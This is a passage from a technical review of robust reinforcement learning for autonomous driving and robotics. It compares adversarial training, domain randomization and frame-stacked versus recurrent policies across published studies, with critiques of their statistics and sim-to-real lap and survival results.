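| SAC | 10% | 25% | 512% |
| OARL, an adversarial method | 2% | 14% | 9% |

The percentages are very large mainly because the attacked standard agents had returns close to zero. The robust agent had no collisions in the highway tests. In normal traffic, attacks increased the SAC agent's collisions almost 15-fold and the OARL agent's by only 6%.

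The robust agent was also the only one with a safety mask, a rule that blocks an action when another car is too close. The mask was active in both training and testing. It could account for much of the difference in collisions, and for some of the difference in return, since collisions lower the return. To separate the effect of the mask from that of robust training, the researchers would have to give a standard agent the same mask.

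OARL is more informative because it had adversarial training but no mask. Based on the percentages, its return without attacks was about 8% higher than SAC's in normal traffic and 10% higher in dense traffic. Adversarial training may therefore have improved nominal performance, but the standard agents were probably undertrained. Each agent trained for 400 episodes of at most 200 steps, or no more than 80,000 decisions. That is less than 1% of the data Ma and colleagues used for their standard policy, although the tasks are different.

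### A loss of speed

A more recent study, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), includes a stronger standard policy and reports a clear loss in nominal performance. Its cars learn to turn left across traffic at an intersection simulated in SUMO, controlling only their acceleration. Like the work of Ma and colleagues, it does not use a zero-sum game. In its method, CARRL, the opponent earns a reward only for causing a collision. The opponent can falsify the car's observations at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps, so it has to learn when an attack would be most dangerous.

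Although attacks are rare, half of each training batch comes from attacked steps. A further constraint limits how much an attack may change the policy's choice of action. Wei and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and tested every resulting policy for 500 episodes. The attack size below is the largest permitted change to any of the 26 numbers the policy observes.

| Method | Success, no attack | Mean speed, no attack | Success, attack size 0.03 | Success, attack size 0.05 | Success, attack size 0.07 |
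|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 12.97 m/s | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| SAC | 89% | 12.81 m/s | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 96% | 12.68 m/s | 68% | 48% | 39% |
| FNI, a safety-focused method | 100% | 12.62 m/s | 44% | 23% | 13% |
| DARRL, an earlier adversarial method | 82% | 12.73 m/s | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| CARRL | 100% | 10.98 m/s | 96% | 96% | 61% |

CARRL extends SAC and seems to improve on its success rate both with and without attacks. But PPO, also a standard method, completed every turn without attacks, while SAC completed only 89%. PPO is therefore the better benchmark for nominal performance, and CARRL drives 15% slower than PPO. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loss and describe it as a shift towards more cautious driving.

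The size of the loss depends on the measure. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it crashes. The speeds over a completed turn add up to the length of the route, however fast the car drove. So if an episode ends when the turn is complete, slow driving lowers the return only through discounting. A car that takes 18 steps instead of 15 loses about 1.5% of its discounted return. CARRL may have lost 15% in speed but very little of the return it was trained to maximise.

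The reward thus did little to encourage speed, and one that penalised time directly might recover some of the speed with little loss of robustness. Driving slowly may also contribute to CARRL's robustness, because it leaves more time to correct a bad decision. Testing a standard policy capped at 11 m/s would show how much of the benefit comes from lower speed alone.

DARRL's 82% success without attacks suggests another source of nominal loss. This method, from a separate 2024 paper by He, Huang and Lv, uses continuous attacks during training. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL whose opponent could attack at every step, and it too did worse than the original CARRL when tested without attacks. They think these policies had too few undisturbed observations to learn ordinary driving. If so, the nominal loss comes partly from how often the opponent attacks in training, which the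 designer can change.

Under continuous attack, CARRL had a 27% lower collision rate than the version trained for such attacks, but also a 6.5% lower success rate. Because it collided less often and completed fewer turns, more of its runs must have ended with the car still waiting or under way. Comparing only collision rates would therefore overstate CARRL's advantage.

### Ice patches and surface labels

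Suddenly driving onto ice changes a car's dynamics, unlike the attacks on observations. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) studied this change in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*. They used BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, but it ran at only about two steps per second when they tried to train a policy in it directly. At that speed, 150 million training steps would take more than two years.

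The researchers therefore recorded eight hours of human driving in BeamNG, half on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice, and trained neural networks to predict how the car moves. Policies could train in these models at about 6,000 steps per second and complete the 150 million steps in seven hours. The researchers then ran the policies in BeamNG without further training.

All the policies trained only on asphalt completed a lap of a dry 2.8 km racetrack. The researchers then added seven ice patches and measured how much of the track each policy covered before losing control. Below, "physics-based" means a learned model that includes tyre and drivetrain equations, and "transformer" means one without built-in physics. Some policies also received a label correctly identifying the surface as asphalt or ice.

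| Model used for training | Training surfaces | Surface label | Share of icy track completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | asphalt | no | 30% ± 26 |
| Physics-based with learned correction | asphalt | no | 40% ± 22 |
| Physics-based with learned correction | asphalt and ice | no | 83% ± 15 |
| Physics-based with learned correction | asphalt and ice | yes | 29% ± 19 |
| Transformer | asphalt | no | 19% ± 19 |
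| Transformer | asphalt and ice | no | 59% ± 13 |
| Transformer | asphalt and ice | yes | 54% ± 14 |

Training on ice helped a great deal with both models, which shows that varied training can improve robustness. But Gu and colleagues did not score the ice-trained policies on the dry track, so it is unknown whether the gain in robustness reduced performance there.

More surprisingly, labels that gave correct information about the road made one policy much worse. With the physics-based model, the label reduced the distance from 83% to 29%, a gap of about seven standard errors. With the transformer, the label changed the distance by less than one standard error, although the policy with the label also held its heading less accurately. The standard errors come from ten test runs of each policy and don't include variation between training runs, so retraining might give a different gap.

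Gu and colleagues suggest that a policy with the label learns to rely on how the model behaves on ice, which doesn't quite match ice in BeamNG. A policy without the label has to react to the car's actual sideways speed and rate of turn, which makes it more cautious and less dependent on errors in the model.

### Policies that know their own dynamics

Some recent systems do give the policy correct information about its car. They train by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation. GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner et al., *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It samples new reward weights for each car at the start of every episode and gives them to the policy, so one network learns to drive according to many preferences.

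*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme and also gives the policy its car's size and dynamics coefficients. Each car has separate coefficients for throttle, steering, acceleration and speed, all sampled between 0.5 and 1.5 and fixed for the whole episode. Ordinary domain randomization would hide these values from the policy. The policy trained over more than 2.4 billion kilometres, and a vision network then learned to supply the road and traffic information from camera images.

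The researchers tested the result on 88 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets photorealistically. The score combines several measures of driving quality, and higher is better.

| Policy | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | Extreme scenarios | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy with full scene data | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.185 | 0.520 |
| TerraTransfer, from camera images | 0.769 | 0.560 | 0.150 | 0.490 |
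| ECO, the strongest published alternative | 0.764 | 0.405 | 0.255 | 0.452 |

In the extreme scenarios, other vehicles may deliberately drive into the car. Xiong and colleagues say that TerraTransfer responds cautiously and often fails to complete its route, which lowers its score. ECO, whose training began with large-scale imitation of human driving, is more robust in these scenarios. TerraTransfer is more robust in the hard scenarios, and the two score almost the same in the easy ones.

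TerraTransfer shows that a policy can drive well when it knows its dynamics. Its scores don't establish whether knowing the coefficients helped, because it didn't include a second policy trained the same way but without access to them. It is therefore weaker evidence than the direct comparison by Gu and colleagues.

### When knowing the dynamics should help

Giving a policy correct information cannot lower the best return it can achieve in the training simulator, because the policy can always ignore the information. Training may still fail to find the best policy. And if the dynamics change after training, even a policy that was optimal in the simulator may do worse with the information than without it.

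In the example of the dry and wet roads, the best steering gains were 1 and 2. Suppose the simulator exaggerates how slippery the wet road is, and the best gain on the real wet road is 1.4. A policy that is given the road condition uses a gain of 2 and has a loss of 0.36. A policy that always uses 1.5 has a loss of 0.01, although it performed worse in the simulator.

This could explain why labels failed on the ice. "Ice" meant something slightly different in the learned model than in BeamNG. In TerraTransfer's training simulator, a steering coefficient of 0.8 always has the same effect because it is a number in the simulator's equations. It is unclear whether the information would still help on a car that follows other equations.

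The policies also differ in how much they can infer from their own observations. Those in the ice experiment observe sideways speed and rate of turn, which reveal a skid as soon as it begins, so a label adds little beyond a slightly earlier warning. When the researchers replaced these measurements with a single speed value, the transformer-trained policy's average distance from its path on the dry track rose from 9 to 50 cm. TerraTransfer's policy has no memory from which to infer how strongly its car responds to commands, so the coefficients provide information it could not otherwise get.

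An engineer can measure a car's size and steering response before it leaves the factory, and both change slowly. But road friction has to be estimated while driving, so a friction value might not help in practice, even if coefficients help in general.

A few more experiments could settle much of this. Gu and colleagues could compare their policies with and without labels, both in the learned model and in BeamNG. If labels help in the model but hurt in BeamNG, the mismatch between the two is probably responsible. If they hurt in both, the cause is training. They could also include many kinds of ice under the same label, so that a policy cannot rely on ice behaving in exactly one way. TerraTransfer lacks a test that hides the coefficients during training and then compares both policies in a simulator with tyre slip.

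### What simulation cannot show

A simulated test covers only changes that the simulator can represent. TerraTransfer's training simulator moves cars by geometric rules in which tyres do not slide, so no choice of coefficients produces a skid. In both SUMO studies, the surrounding cars follow a fixed driving rule that adjusts their speed to the traffic ahead. A policy that is robust to false observations in that traffic may still fail when another driver drifts out of lane.

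The attacks may not resemble real faults either. CARRL's opponent can change each observed distance, speed and direction separately, in whatever combination is most harmful, whereas a dirty camera or badly aligned sensor would distort many of these values together. Real faults could therefore be milder than the attack, but they can also last much longer than five steps or exceed the attack's size limit.

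A policy can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator it is trained in. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the transformer predicted the car's motion most accurately, and the policy trained in it had the highest success rate when tested in that same model. In BeamNG, that policy followed the dry track no more closely than the one trained in the physics-based model, and its steering commands changed 4.6 times as much from step to step. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to use small errors in the transformer that don't exist in BeamNG. BeamNG is also a simulator, so the ranking could change again on a real car.

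Even an accurate simulator can miss rare failures if it runs too few episodes. CARRL had no collisions in 2,500 test episodes without attacks, 500 for each of five trained policies. If the episodes are independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.12% at the 95% confidence level, or about one crash in 830 left turns, which would be unacceptable on the road. For the 200 summer and winter runs that most standard networks completed in VISTA, the corresponding limit is 1.5%. Simulators can run many more episodes, which would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not test the policies in conditions the simulator leaves out.

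## Experiments on frame-stacked and recurrent policies

In theory, a policy with memory can identify the car it is driving and avoid part of the compromise that a memoryless policy has to make. One driving study claims that frame-stacked policies perform better and recurrent policies are more robust, but its evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Several other comparisons are better controlled, but most involve games or robots, and their results conflict on which design does better.

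### The Delft thesis

In the bachelor thesis *Effects of Partial Observability Solver Methods on Training and Final Policies*, Çil (2023) trained three deep Q-network agents in the CARLA simulator. A deep Q-network estimates the return of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. One agent received a stack of four frames, another received single frames and had an LSTM layer, and the third had both the frame stack and the LSTM layer. Each trained for 500,000 steps and then drove ten episodes in each of three towns. The reward favoured speed and penalised collisions, speeding and sharp cornering. An episode ended when the car crashed, left its lane, reached its destination or ran out of time.

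The stacked agent had the highest mean return in every town, but the LSTM agent's returns had a lower standard deviation between episodes. Çil took this as evidence of robustness and concluded that choosing between the two designs involves a trade-off between performance and robustness.

A low standard deviation of return doesn't show that a policy is robust. When a car collects reward until it makes a mistake, a worse policy usually has a smaller spread of returns. For example, if a car earns 1 point per step and has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, its return has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 100. At a 2% chance of crashing, both fall to about 50. The second car's returns vary less, but 18% of its episodes end within ten steps, compared with 10% for the first.

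The thesis results fit this explanation. The stacked agent did especially well in a town whose road is an endless loop, where a good run can last a long time, and its returns there also varied a great deal. The agent with both kinds of memory had a low standard deviation and the lowest mean. Çil did not call it robust, because it had lost skills it learned earlier and tended to stand still. This judgement is sensible, but it is based on a different standard from the one used to call the LSTM agent "more robust".

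Ten episodes are also too few to measure the spread of returns well. If returns are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. One agent's measured standard deviation would have to be about twice the other's for the difference to be statistically significant.

Another problem is that Çil used one seed for all three agents, chosen after trying several because it did not seem to favour or harm any of them. A single run per design cannot separate the effect of the design from luck. The agent with both kinds of memory shows how much this can matter. By 130,000 steps it had reached about the return with which the stacked agent finished training. It began to decline after 360,000 steps and ended at about 18, compared with roughly 140 for the stacked agent and 90 for the LSTM agent. The ranking might have been different if training had stopped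 at 350,000 steps.

The LSTM agent also had little chance to benefit from a long memory. Çil trained it on sequences of four steps, which span only 0.3 seconds, so training did not directly encourage it to retain anything older than what the stack already contained. He suggests that longer sequences might have improved its return. The stacked agent was close to a tested public implementation, whereas Çil had to build the other two himself.

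Finally, the thesis did not vary friction, actuator delay or sensor noise. Testing in different towns is a useful check of whether an agent copes with different roads, but the standard deviation within a town does not measure this. To show a trade-off, the LSTM agent would have needed a higher score than the stacked agent under some stated change in conditions, but it had a lower mean in all three towns.

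### Missing frames in Atari games

Çil's LSTM design follows Hausknecht and Stone, who experimented on Atari games. They blanked each frame with a probability of one half, so that a network had to infer the positions and speeds of objects from incomplete information. In Pong, they compared a network given a stack of ten frames with an LSTM trained over ten steps, so both had the same length of history.

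The table shows some of their scores. Each network trained and played under the same conditions, with either complete or blanked frames.

| Game | LSTM, complete frames | Stack, complete frames | LSTM, half blanked | Stack, half blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | not reported | not reported | 12.1 | −9.9 |

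With complete frames, the difference between the LSTM and the frame stack was statistically significant in only two of nine games. The LSTM did better at Frostbite and the stack did better at Beam Rider. With blanked frames, the difference was significant in two of ten games, with the LSTM ahead at Pong and the stack again ahead at Beam Rider. The LSTM's large advantage at Frostbite disappeared when frames were missing. These results do not fit a general rule that stacks perform better and recurrent networks are more robust.

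The evidence for recurrence is better when frames go missing only after training, since the LSTM networks then kept a larger share of their original scores. However, a network can keep a larger share without scoring higher. In Frostbite, the two designs scored about the same with blanked frames, but this was 84% of the frame-stacked network's score with complete frames and only 14% of the LSTM's. Those percentages compare networks trained separately for each condition, but shares can mislead in the same way when a single network is tested under both.

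Hausknecht and Stone also tried giving an LSTM a stack of four frames, eight years before the thesis described this combination as new. Stacking the frames did not improve the scores, and they suspected that the larger network had overfitted.

### Noisy sensors on a simulated highway

Random noise is closer to what a driving policy faces in bad weather. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), another Delft bachelor thesis, measured its effect across a range of noise levels. Rodić used PPO to train a memoryless policy and an LSTM policy on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving on a simulated highway. He trained each design with five seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes at every noise level.

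The memoryless policy's mean return on the pole task fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at the highest noise level. On the highway task it fell from about 30 to 10. The table shows how much higher or lower the LSTM policy's return was than the memoryless policy's.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Difference on the pole task | Difference on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not reported |
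| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

The LSTM policy fits the observed pattern. On both tasks, it performed worse under low noise and better under high noise, and every difference in the table was statistically significant.

The LSTM policy's lower score without noise probably doesn't reflect a trade-off at the optimum, though. In the pole task, policies observe the full state, including velocities, so they don't need memory when there is no noise. The memoryless policy nearly reached the maximum score of 500. An LSTM policy could come close to that while barely using its memory, so most of the 229 points it lost must come from training or from the particular network. Rodić gave the LSTM only ten units and trained the two designs with different settings. The LSTM policy's return was about 270 without noise and 290 at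 the highest noise level, which suggests that it had learned a mediocre way of balancing that depended little on precise measurements.

The summary measure in the thesis hides this. It divides each policy's average return over all noise levels by its return without noise, and it ranks the LSTM policy first on the pole task. But the memoryless policy's actual return, averaged over the six noise levels, was 91 points higher than the LSTM policy's. The LSTM policy ranked first largely because its return without noise was lower. It would still be the better choice of the two for someone who cares only about the highest noise level.

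Adding noise to the observations during training was at least as effective as adding memory. On the highway, a memoryless policy trained this way kept a return of more than 18 at the highest noise level, compared with about 14 for the LSTM policy trained without noise. Rodić also concludes that noise training preserved performance in clean conditions. The details are less certain because the thesis gives two different values for the training noise and is inconsistent about which method was most robust.

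Zhang and Chen studied a harsher version of this problem, in which a learned adversary chooses the observation errors. In simulated robot control, they found that LSTM policies could be more robust to such attacks than memoryless ones. Averaging over time partly cancels random noise, but an adversary can push every reading in the same direction, so the two results support using memory for different reasons.

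### Unknown dynamics

Memory can also help a policy infer how the system it controls responds to commands. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, using a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. In simulation, they randomized 95 physical parameters, including masses, friction and the delay between commands. The policies received velocities directly, so they needed memory mainly to identify the dynamics. The researchers trained four policies of each type, then tested the designs on a real arm.

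| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The LSTM had the highest success rate in both settings, so the results show no sign of a trade-off between the two kinds of memory. But Peng and colleagues did not report scores in a simulation with fixed, familiar dynamics, so it is unclear whether any of the policies gave up nominal performance. On the real arm, the LSTM's lead over the fixed-history policy was only 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

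Success depended more on what was randomized in training than on the policy's design. An LSTM policy trained with a fixed delay between commands succeeded in 29% of real-world trials, and one trained without sensor noise succeeded in 25%. Both did worse than the memoryless policy trained with full randomization. A recurrent policy can learn to identify a delay only if the delay varies in training.

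Two studies of walking robots reached opposite conclusions. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports ten training runs for each combination of network type and training method. Without randomization, LSTM policies earned clearly higher rewards than memoryless ones in simulation, but the two performed about equally well on the real robot. The researchers think the LSTM had overfitted to the simulator. Randomization made both designs better at staying upright under changed dynamics, and the LSTM policies trained this way did best. In this study, memory improved nominal performance even without randomization, but it improved robustness only when training included randomization.

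*Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) reports that a memoryless policy trained with randomization did best in all tests on a real humanoid robot. A policy given a history of observations earned similar rewards in simulation and performed about as well when the robot stepped in place. The LSTM had the lowest training reward, and the researchers did not test it on the robot because they feared it would be too slow to run in real time.

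### A lane keeper for snowy roads

A driving experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of recurrence. In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025) trained four lane-keeping controllers in CARLA on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6. They added artificial snowflakes to the images and hid some of the lane markings. For three of the controllers, an adversary supplied 10% of each steering and throttle command during training. The researchers then tested all four on 50 random routes with the friction coefficient lowered to 0.5.

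| Controller | Adversary in training | Recurrent memory | Typical distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, a standard algorithm | no | no | 0.42 m |
| AR-DDPG | yes | no | 0.34 m |
| AR-RDPG | yes | yes | 0.27 m |
| AR-CADPG, with visual attention | yes | no | 0.23 m |

Recurrence, the main difference between AR-DDPG and AR-RDPG, reduced the error by 21%. Adversarial training without memory had reduced it by 19%. The recurrent controller's errors also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.14 m instead of 0.17 m. Unlike in Çil's thesis, the lower spread came with a better average.

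However, the most accurate controller, AR-CADPG, had no recurrent memory. Aghdasian and colleagues partly credit temporal memory for their results, but in their equations the controller computes each command from the current image, speed, position and heading. It learned directly from camera images, while the other three controllers relied on a separate network to locate the lane. Better vision may therefore have helped more than memory did.

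The experiment measures performance only on the more slippery road, not at the training friction of 0.6 or on a dry road, so it doesn't show whether the recurrent controller performs worse in those conditions. The change in friction is also small. The paper does not mention repeated training runs, so the 7 cm difference could partly reflect a lucky run.

### How long a stack should be

The best amount of history depends on the task and on how well training works. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, tested this in simulations of two humanoid robots, with ten seeds for each main comparison. On one robot, the Unitree H1, the mean return was 77.9 with a single frame and 99.1 with a stack of eight. With sixteen frames, the return was lower than with eight and varied strongly between seeds.

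Since a policy can ignore the older frames, the drop at sixteen frames must come from training. With the learning rate doubled, both the eight-frame and sixteen-frame policies levelled off at lower returns.

Their single-frame policy also scored 48 points above the published result of about 30 for the same task, a gain they attribute mostly to their training setup. This gain is more than twice the 21 points that stacking added, so a researcher who compares a carefully tuned design with a published baseline could easily mistake the effect of better tuning for the benefit of memory.

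All the recurrent policies did better than the stacked one on the H1. Leeftink and colleagues then added a training signal that encouraged the recurrent state to encode how the expected return changes with the observations. This improved the mean return of every recurrent network on both robots and stabilized training for one type of network on the other robot. The recurrent design stayed the same, so it was capable of more than the earlier scores showed. These experiments don't include a separate test with changed dynamics or noisier sensors, so they don't measure robustness.

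### When history teaches the wrong lesson

In imitation learning, giving a policy more history can improve its test results but make it drive worse. Human drivers rarely change their actions from one moment to the next, so a network can predict most of them by repeating the previous one. It can do this even without receiving past actions as input, because a stack of frames shows whether the car is moving, which largely reveals whether the driver was braking.

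Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds on average and sets off as soon as it turns green. At 20 steps per second, the driver's action changes once in 600 steps. A network that always repeats the last action is wrong on only 0.17% of the recorded steps. A memoryless network that has to identify the light's color, and gets it wrong 5% of the time, makes about 30 times as many errors. But the network that repeats its last action never leaves the light when it drives the car itself.

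Even an ideal predictor can fall into this trap. Suppose it knows that the last action was to brake, and the light now looks green. In the recordings, the light has either just changed, which has a probability of 1 in 600, or the network has misread it, which has a probability of 1 in 20. The chance that the driver sets off at this step is then only

$$\frac{0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{600}}{0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{600} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{599}{600}} \approx 3\%.$$

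The most likely action is to keep braking. If misreadings are independent, further green readings don't change this, because the recorded driver never stayed stopped at a light that had already turned green, so the network treats each earlier green reading as another misreading. It has learned the recordings correctly, but by continuing to brake it has reached a situation they don't contain.

Wen and co-authors called this the copycat problem in 2020. To address it, they trained the network to discard information about the previous action that it does not need to predict the next one.

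A network that only repeats its last action can also look robust. Its prediction error on recorded data stays at 0.17% even when the camera image is blanked, so on such a test it would beat the memoryless network in both accuracy and robustness. The failure appears only when the network controls the car.

Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because the policy is trained on the results of its own actions. A car that stays stopped at a green light earns no reward for progress, so training can correct this behavior. The agents in Çil's thesis learned this way, so copying a human driver cannot explain their results.

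### What a fair test would measure

A fair comparison would give the same observations and past commands to a memoryless policy, frame-stacked policies with several stack lengths, and a recurrent policy. The recurrent policy should train on sequences at least as long as the longest stack. Each design also needs the same number of tuning runs, since the best learning rate for one may be poor for another.

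"Equal training" also needs a definition. In Hausknecht and Stone's timings, a training update took 77 milliseconds for an LSTM over ten steps and 27 for a stack of ten frames. The LSTM would therefore use almost three times as much computing time if both networks received the same number of updates, and would get about a third as many updates if both received the same computing time. A study could report both comparisons.

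A task with a known best score, such as the pole task without noise, would help researchers detect poor training before they draw conclusions about memory.

The number of seeds should depend on how much results vary. The eight-frame policy's returns on the H1 had a standard deviation of 17 between seeds. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 46 training runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two designs. Ten runs of each are enough only for differences of about 22 points or more. Extra test episodes make the score of each trained policy more precise but don't replace extra training runs.

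The researcher should also choose the perturbations and their ranges before seeing any results. For a driving policy, a useful set would separate the reasons why memory might help:

- Independent noise in each camera reading, which a policy can average out over time.
- A constant offset in the camera's position estimate, which averaging cannot remove.
- Friction or steering delay that stays constant throughout an episode, so that the policy has time to identify it.
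- Friction that changes every few seconds, so that what the policy has learned soon becomes outdated.
- Missing frames, at several rates.

If memory helps a recurrent policy by letting it infer the car's dynamics, it should help more when friction is constant than when friction keeps changing. If resetting the policy's internal state every second leaves its score unchanged, long-term memory is not the reason for its robustness.

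Results should include the raw score at every level of each perturbation. Dividing by the score in clean conditions favours policies that score low in those conditions, and an average can hide a failure at one setting. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low by chance, so the researcher should rerun the worst setting with new episodes. If an adversary chooses the perturbation, the researcher has to train it separately against each policy, with the same budget, because an attack designed for one network may fail against another.

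Even then, one policy per design is not enough. Each design can produce a range of policies, depending on how much the researcher randomizes the training conditions. Suppose a test gave these scores:

| Policy | Nominal score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked, no randomization | 140 | 30 |
| Stacked, moderate randomization | 125 | 70 |
| Recurrent, no randomization | 90 | 60 |
| Recurrent, moderate randomization | 130 | 85 |

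Without randomization, the stacked policy does better in nominal conditions and the recurrent policy does better in the worst case, so a researcher who trained only this way would report a trade-off. But a stacked policy trained with moderate randomization beats the unrandomized recurrent policy on both scores. A recurrent policy trained with moderate randomization has a nominal score of 130 and beats both of those policies in the worst case. Comparing the designs requires training each at many levels of randomization and plotting the nominal score against the worst-case score. If one design's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that design is better on both scores. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much nominal performance the engineer is willing to give up.

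## Tests on physical vehicles

A simulator can test a policy on exactly the vehicle model it trained on, but a real car always differs from that model, even on a dry road with new tyres. Every lap on a real track is therefore partly a test of robustness, and a policy that scores lower than another in the simulator's nominal test can score higher on the real car in ordinary conditions.

### Why the simulated loser can win on the road

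In the example of the dry and wet roads, the nominal gain was 1 and the worst-case optimum was 1.5. Suppose the simulator overestimates the dry road's grip, so that the best gain on the real dry road is 1.3, or 1.1 if the error is smaller.

| Gain | Cost on the simulated dry road | Real dry road, best gain 1.3 | Real dry road, best gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

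The robust gain outperforms the nominal gain on the real road whenever the best real gain is above 1.25. This is consistent with the trade-off at the optimum, which only rules out the robust policy doing better on the plant that the nominal policy was optimised for. A controller designed for the true dynamics would use a gain of 1.3 and outperform both. Nobody has that controller for a real car, so a physical test usually compares policies that were all optimised for a slightly inaccurate model of the car.

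### A race car against model predictive control

Czechmanowski and colleagues report the most detailed lap times. They used a car from F1TENTH, an open platform for small autonomous race cars. These cars are usually built at 1:10 scale, but theirs has a 1:8 chassis. It raced on an L-shaped indoor track 17 m long and 1 m wide, and a motion-capture system measured its position.

The researchers fitted a model of the car and its tyres to 36 minutes of driving by an expert. The model includes the lag of the steering, which moves towards the commanded angle $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ at the rate

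$$\dot\delta = \frac{\delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta}{T_\delta},$$

where $T_\delta$ is a time constant. Wheel speed follows an equation of the same form. The policy observes the car's velocities, yaw rate, steering angle and wheel speed, its position and heading relative to the centreline, its last commands, and the curvature and width of the track ahead. It commands a steering angle and the rate at which the target wheel speed changes.

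At the start of each training episode, the simulator multiplied either the friction alone or all the vehicle's parameters, such as mass and inertia, by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. For the main track tests, the researchers chose the policy trained with only the friction varied, at a standard deviation of 0.02. They compared it with a model predictive controller (MPC) that used the same model of the car, and with a driver who had finished fifth in a Polish indoor championship. Each drove 20 laps. The last column gives the car's distance beyond the track limits, summed over time.

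| Driver | Fastest lap within limits | Mean lap | Off-track error per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 ± 0.10 s | 0.00216 m·s |
| Learned policy, no actuator lag in training | 6.430 s | 6.785 ± 0.22 s | 0.00118 m·s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 ± 0.17 s | 0.00083 m·s |
| Human expert | 5.847 s | 5.939 ± 0.19 s | 0.01970 m·s |

The learned policy clearly beat the human, but its advantage over MPC is less certain. Its best lap was faster than MPC's, but their mean lap times differ by 0.036 s, which is less than one standard error if the laps are independent. MPC also strayed outside the track less than half as much as the learned policy did.

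Scores in simulation did not predict these results well. The researchers also trained a policy that commanded the wheel speed directly, and in simulation it performed about as well as the main policy. On the real track, it often ran more than 20 cm outside the limits and could not complete ten laps without a crash.

Leaving the actuator lag out of the training simulator increased the mean lap time by 18%, because the policy steered too late. This slower policy had a smaller off-track error than the main one, so it would seem more robust if judged by that measure alone. *Sim2Real-AD* describes a similar effect in simulation. One policy's collision rate fell sharply after a switch to a less accurate view of its surroundings, but largely because it drove shorter, more cautious trips.

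### Does randomization help on the real car?

If randomization works as intended, it should make simulated laps slower and real laps better. The randomization experiment of Czechmanowski and colleagues can't confirm this, because they report only one set of laps for each setting and the paper does not make clear whether those laps were simulated or real. If they were real, the trade-off between lap time and off-track error exists on the track. Simulated laps would show how much randomization slows the car in the simulator, but not how much it helps on the track. Testing the idea would require both simulated and real laps for every setting, preferably with several training runs each.

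Experiments with a bicycle robot showed a clearer reversal. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with randomization and sensor noise and another with neither. They then compared the two in simulation without any randomization, using 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels.

| Training | Survival, easiest level | Survival, hardest level | Mean speed, all levels | On the real robot |
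|---|---|---|---|---|
| With randomization and noise | 94% | 78% | 2.71 m/s | policies of this kind rode up to 242 m of trail |
| With neither | 95% | 88% | 2.60 m/s | vibrated strongly and fell at once |

Averaged over the levels, the policy without randomization failed about half as often in simulation as the policy with it, though it was 4% slower. It could not ride at all on the physical vehicle, so choosing the policy with fewer simulated failures would have been a mistake.

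The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomizing the dynamics, because the researchers removed the sensor noise at the same time. A policy trained without noisy measurements might be expected to shake violently, so the noise could have mattered more than the randomization. The comparison also uses a single seed and has no intermediate settings.

The same project included a weak test of how much randomization is enough. Before the last of four days on the trail, the team slightly widened the randomization ranges. The distance the robot covered before falling did not change significantly from the previous test day. But the two days included only 45 runs in total, and the team had also adjusted other settings.

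Theory offers little help in choosing the randomization ranges. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under randomization assume a finite set of actions, but steering angles are continuous.

Data from the real car can also reduce the gap. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for a miniature race car in a randomized simulator, but it performed worse than MPC on the real track. Three more hours of training on the real car brought its lap times close to MPC's and halved its track-limit violations. Much of the earlier deficit was therefore probably due to model errors rather than an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

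### Slippery floors and loss of control

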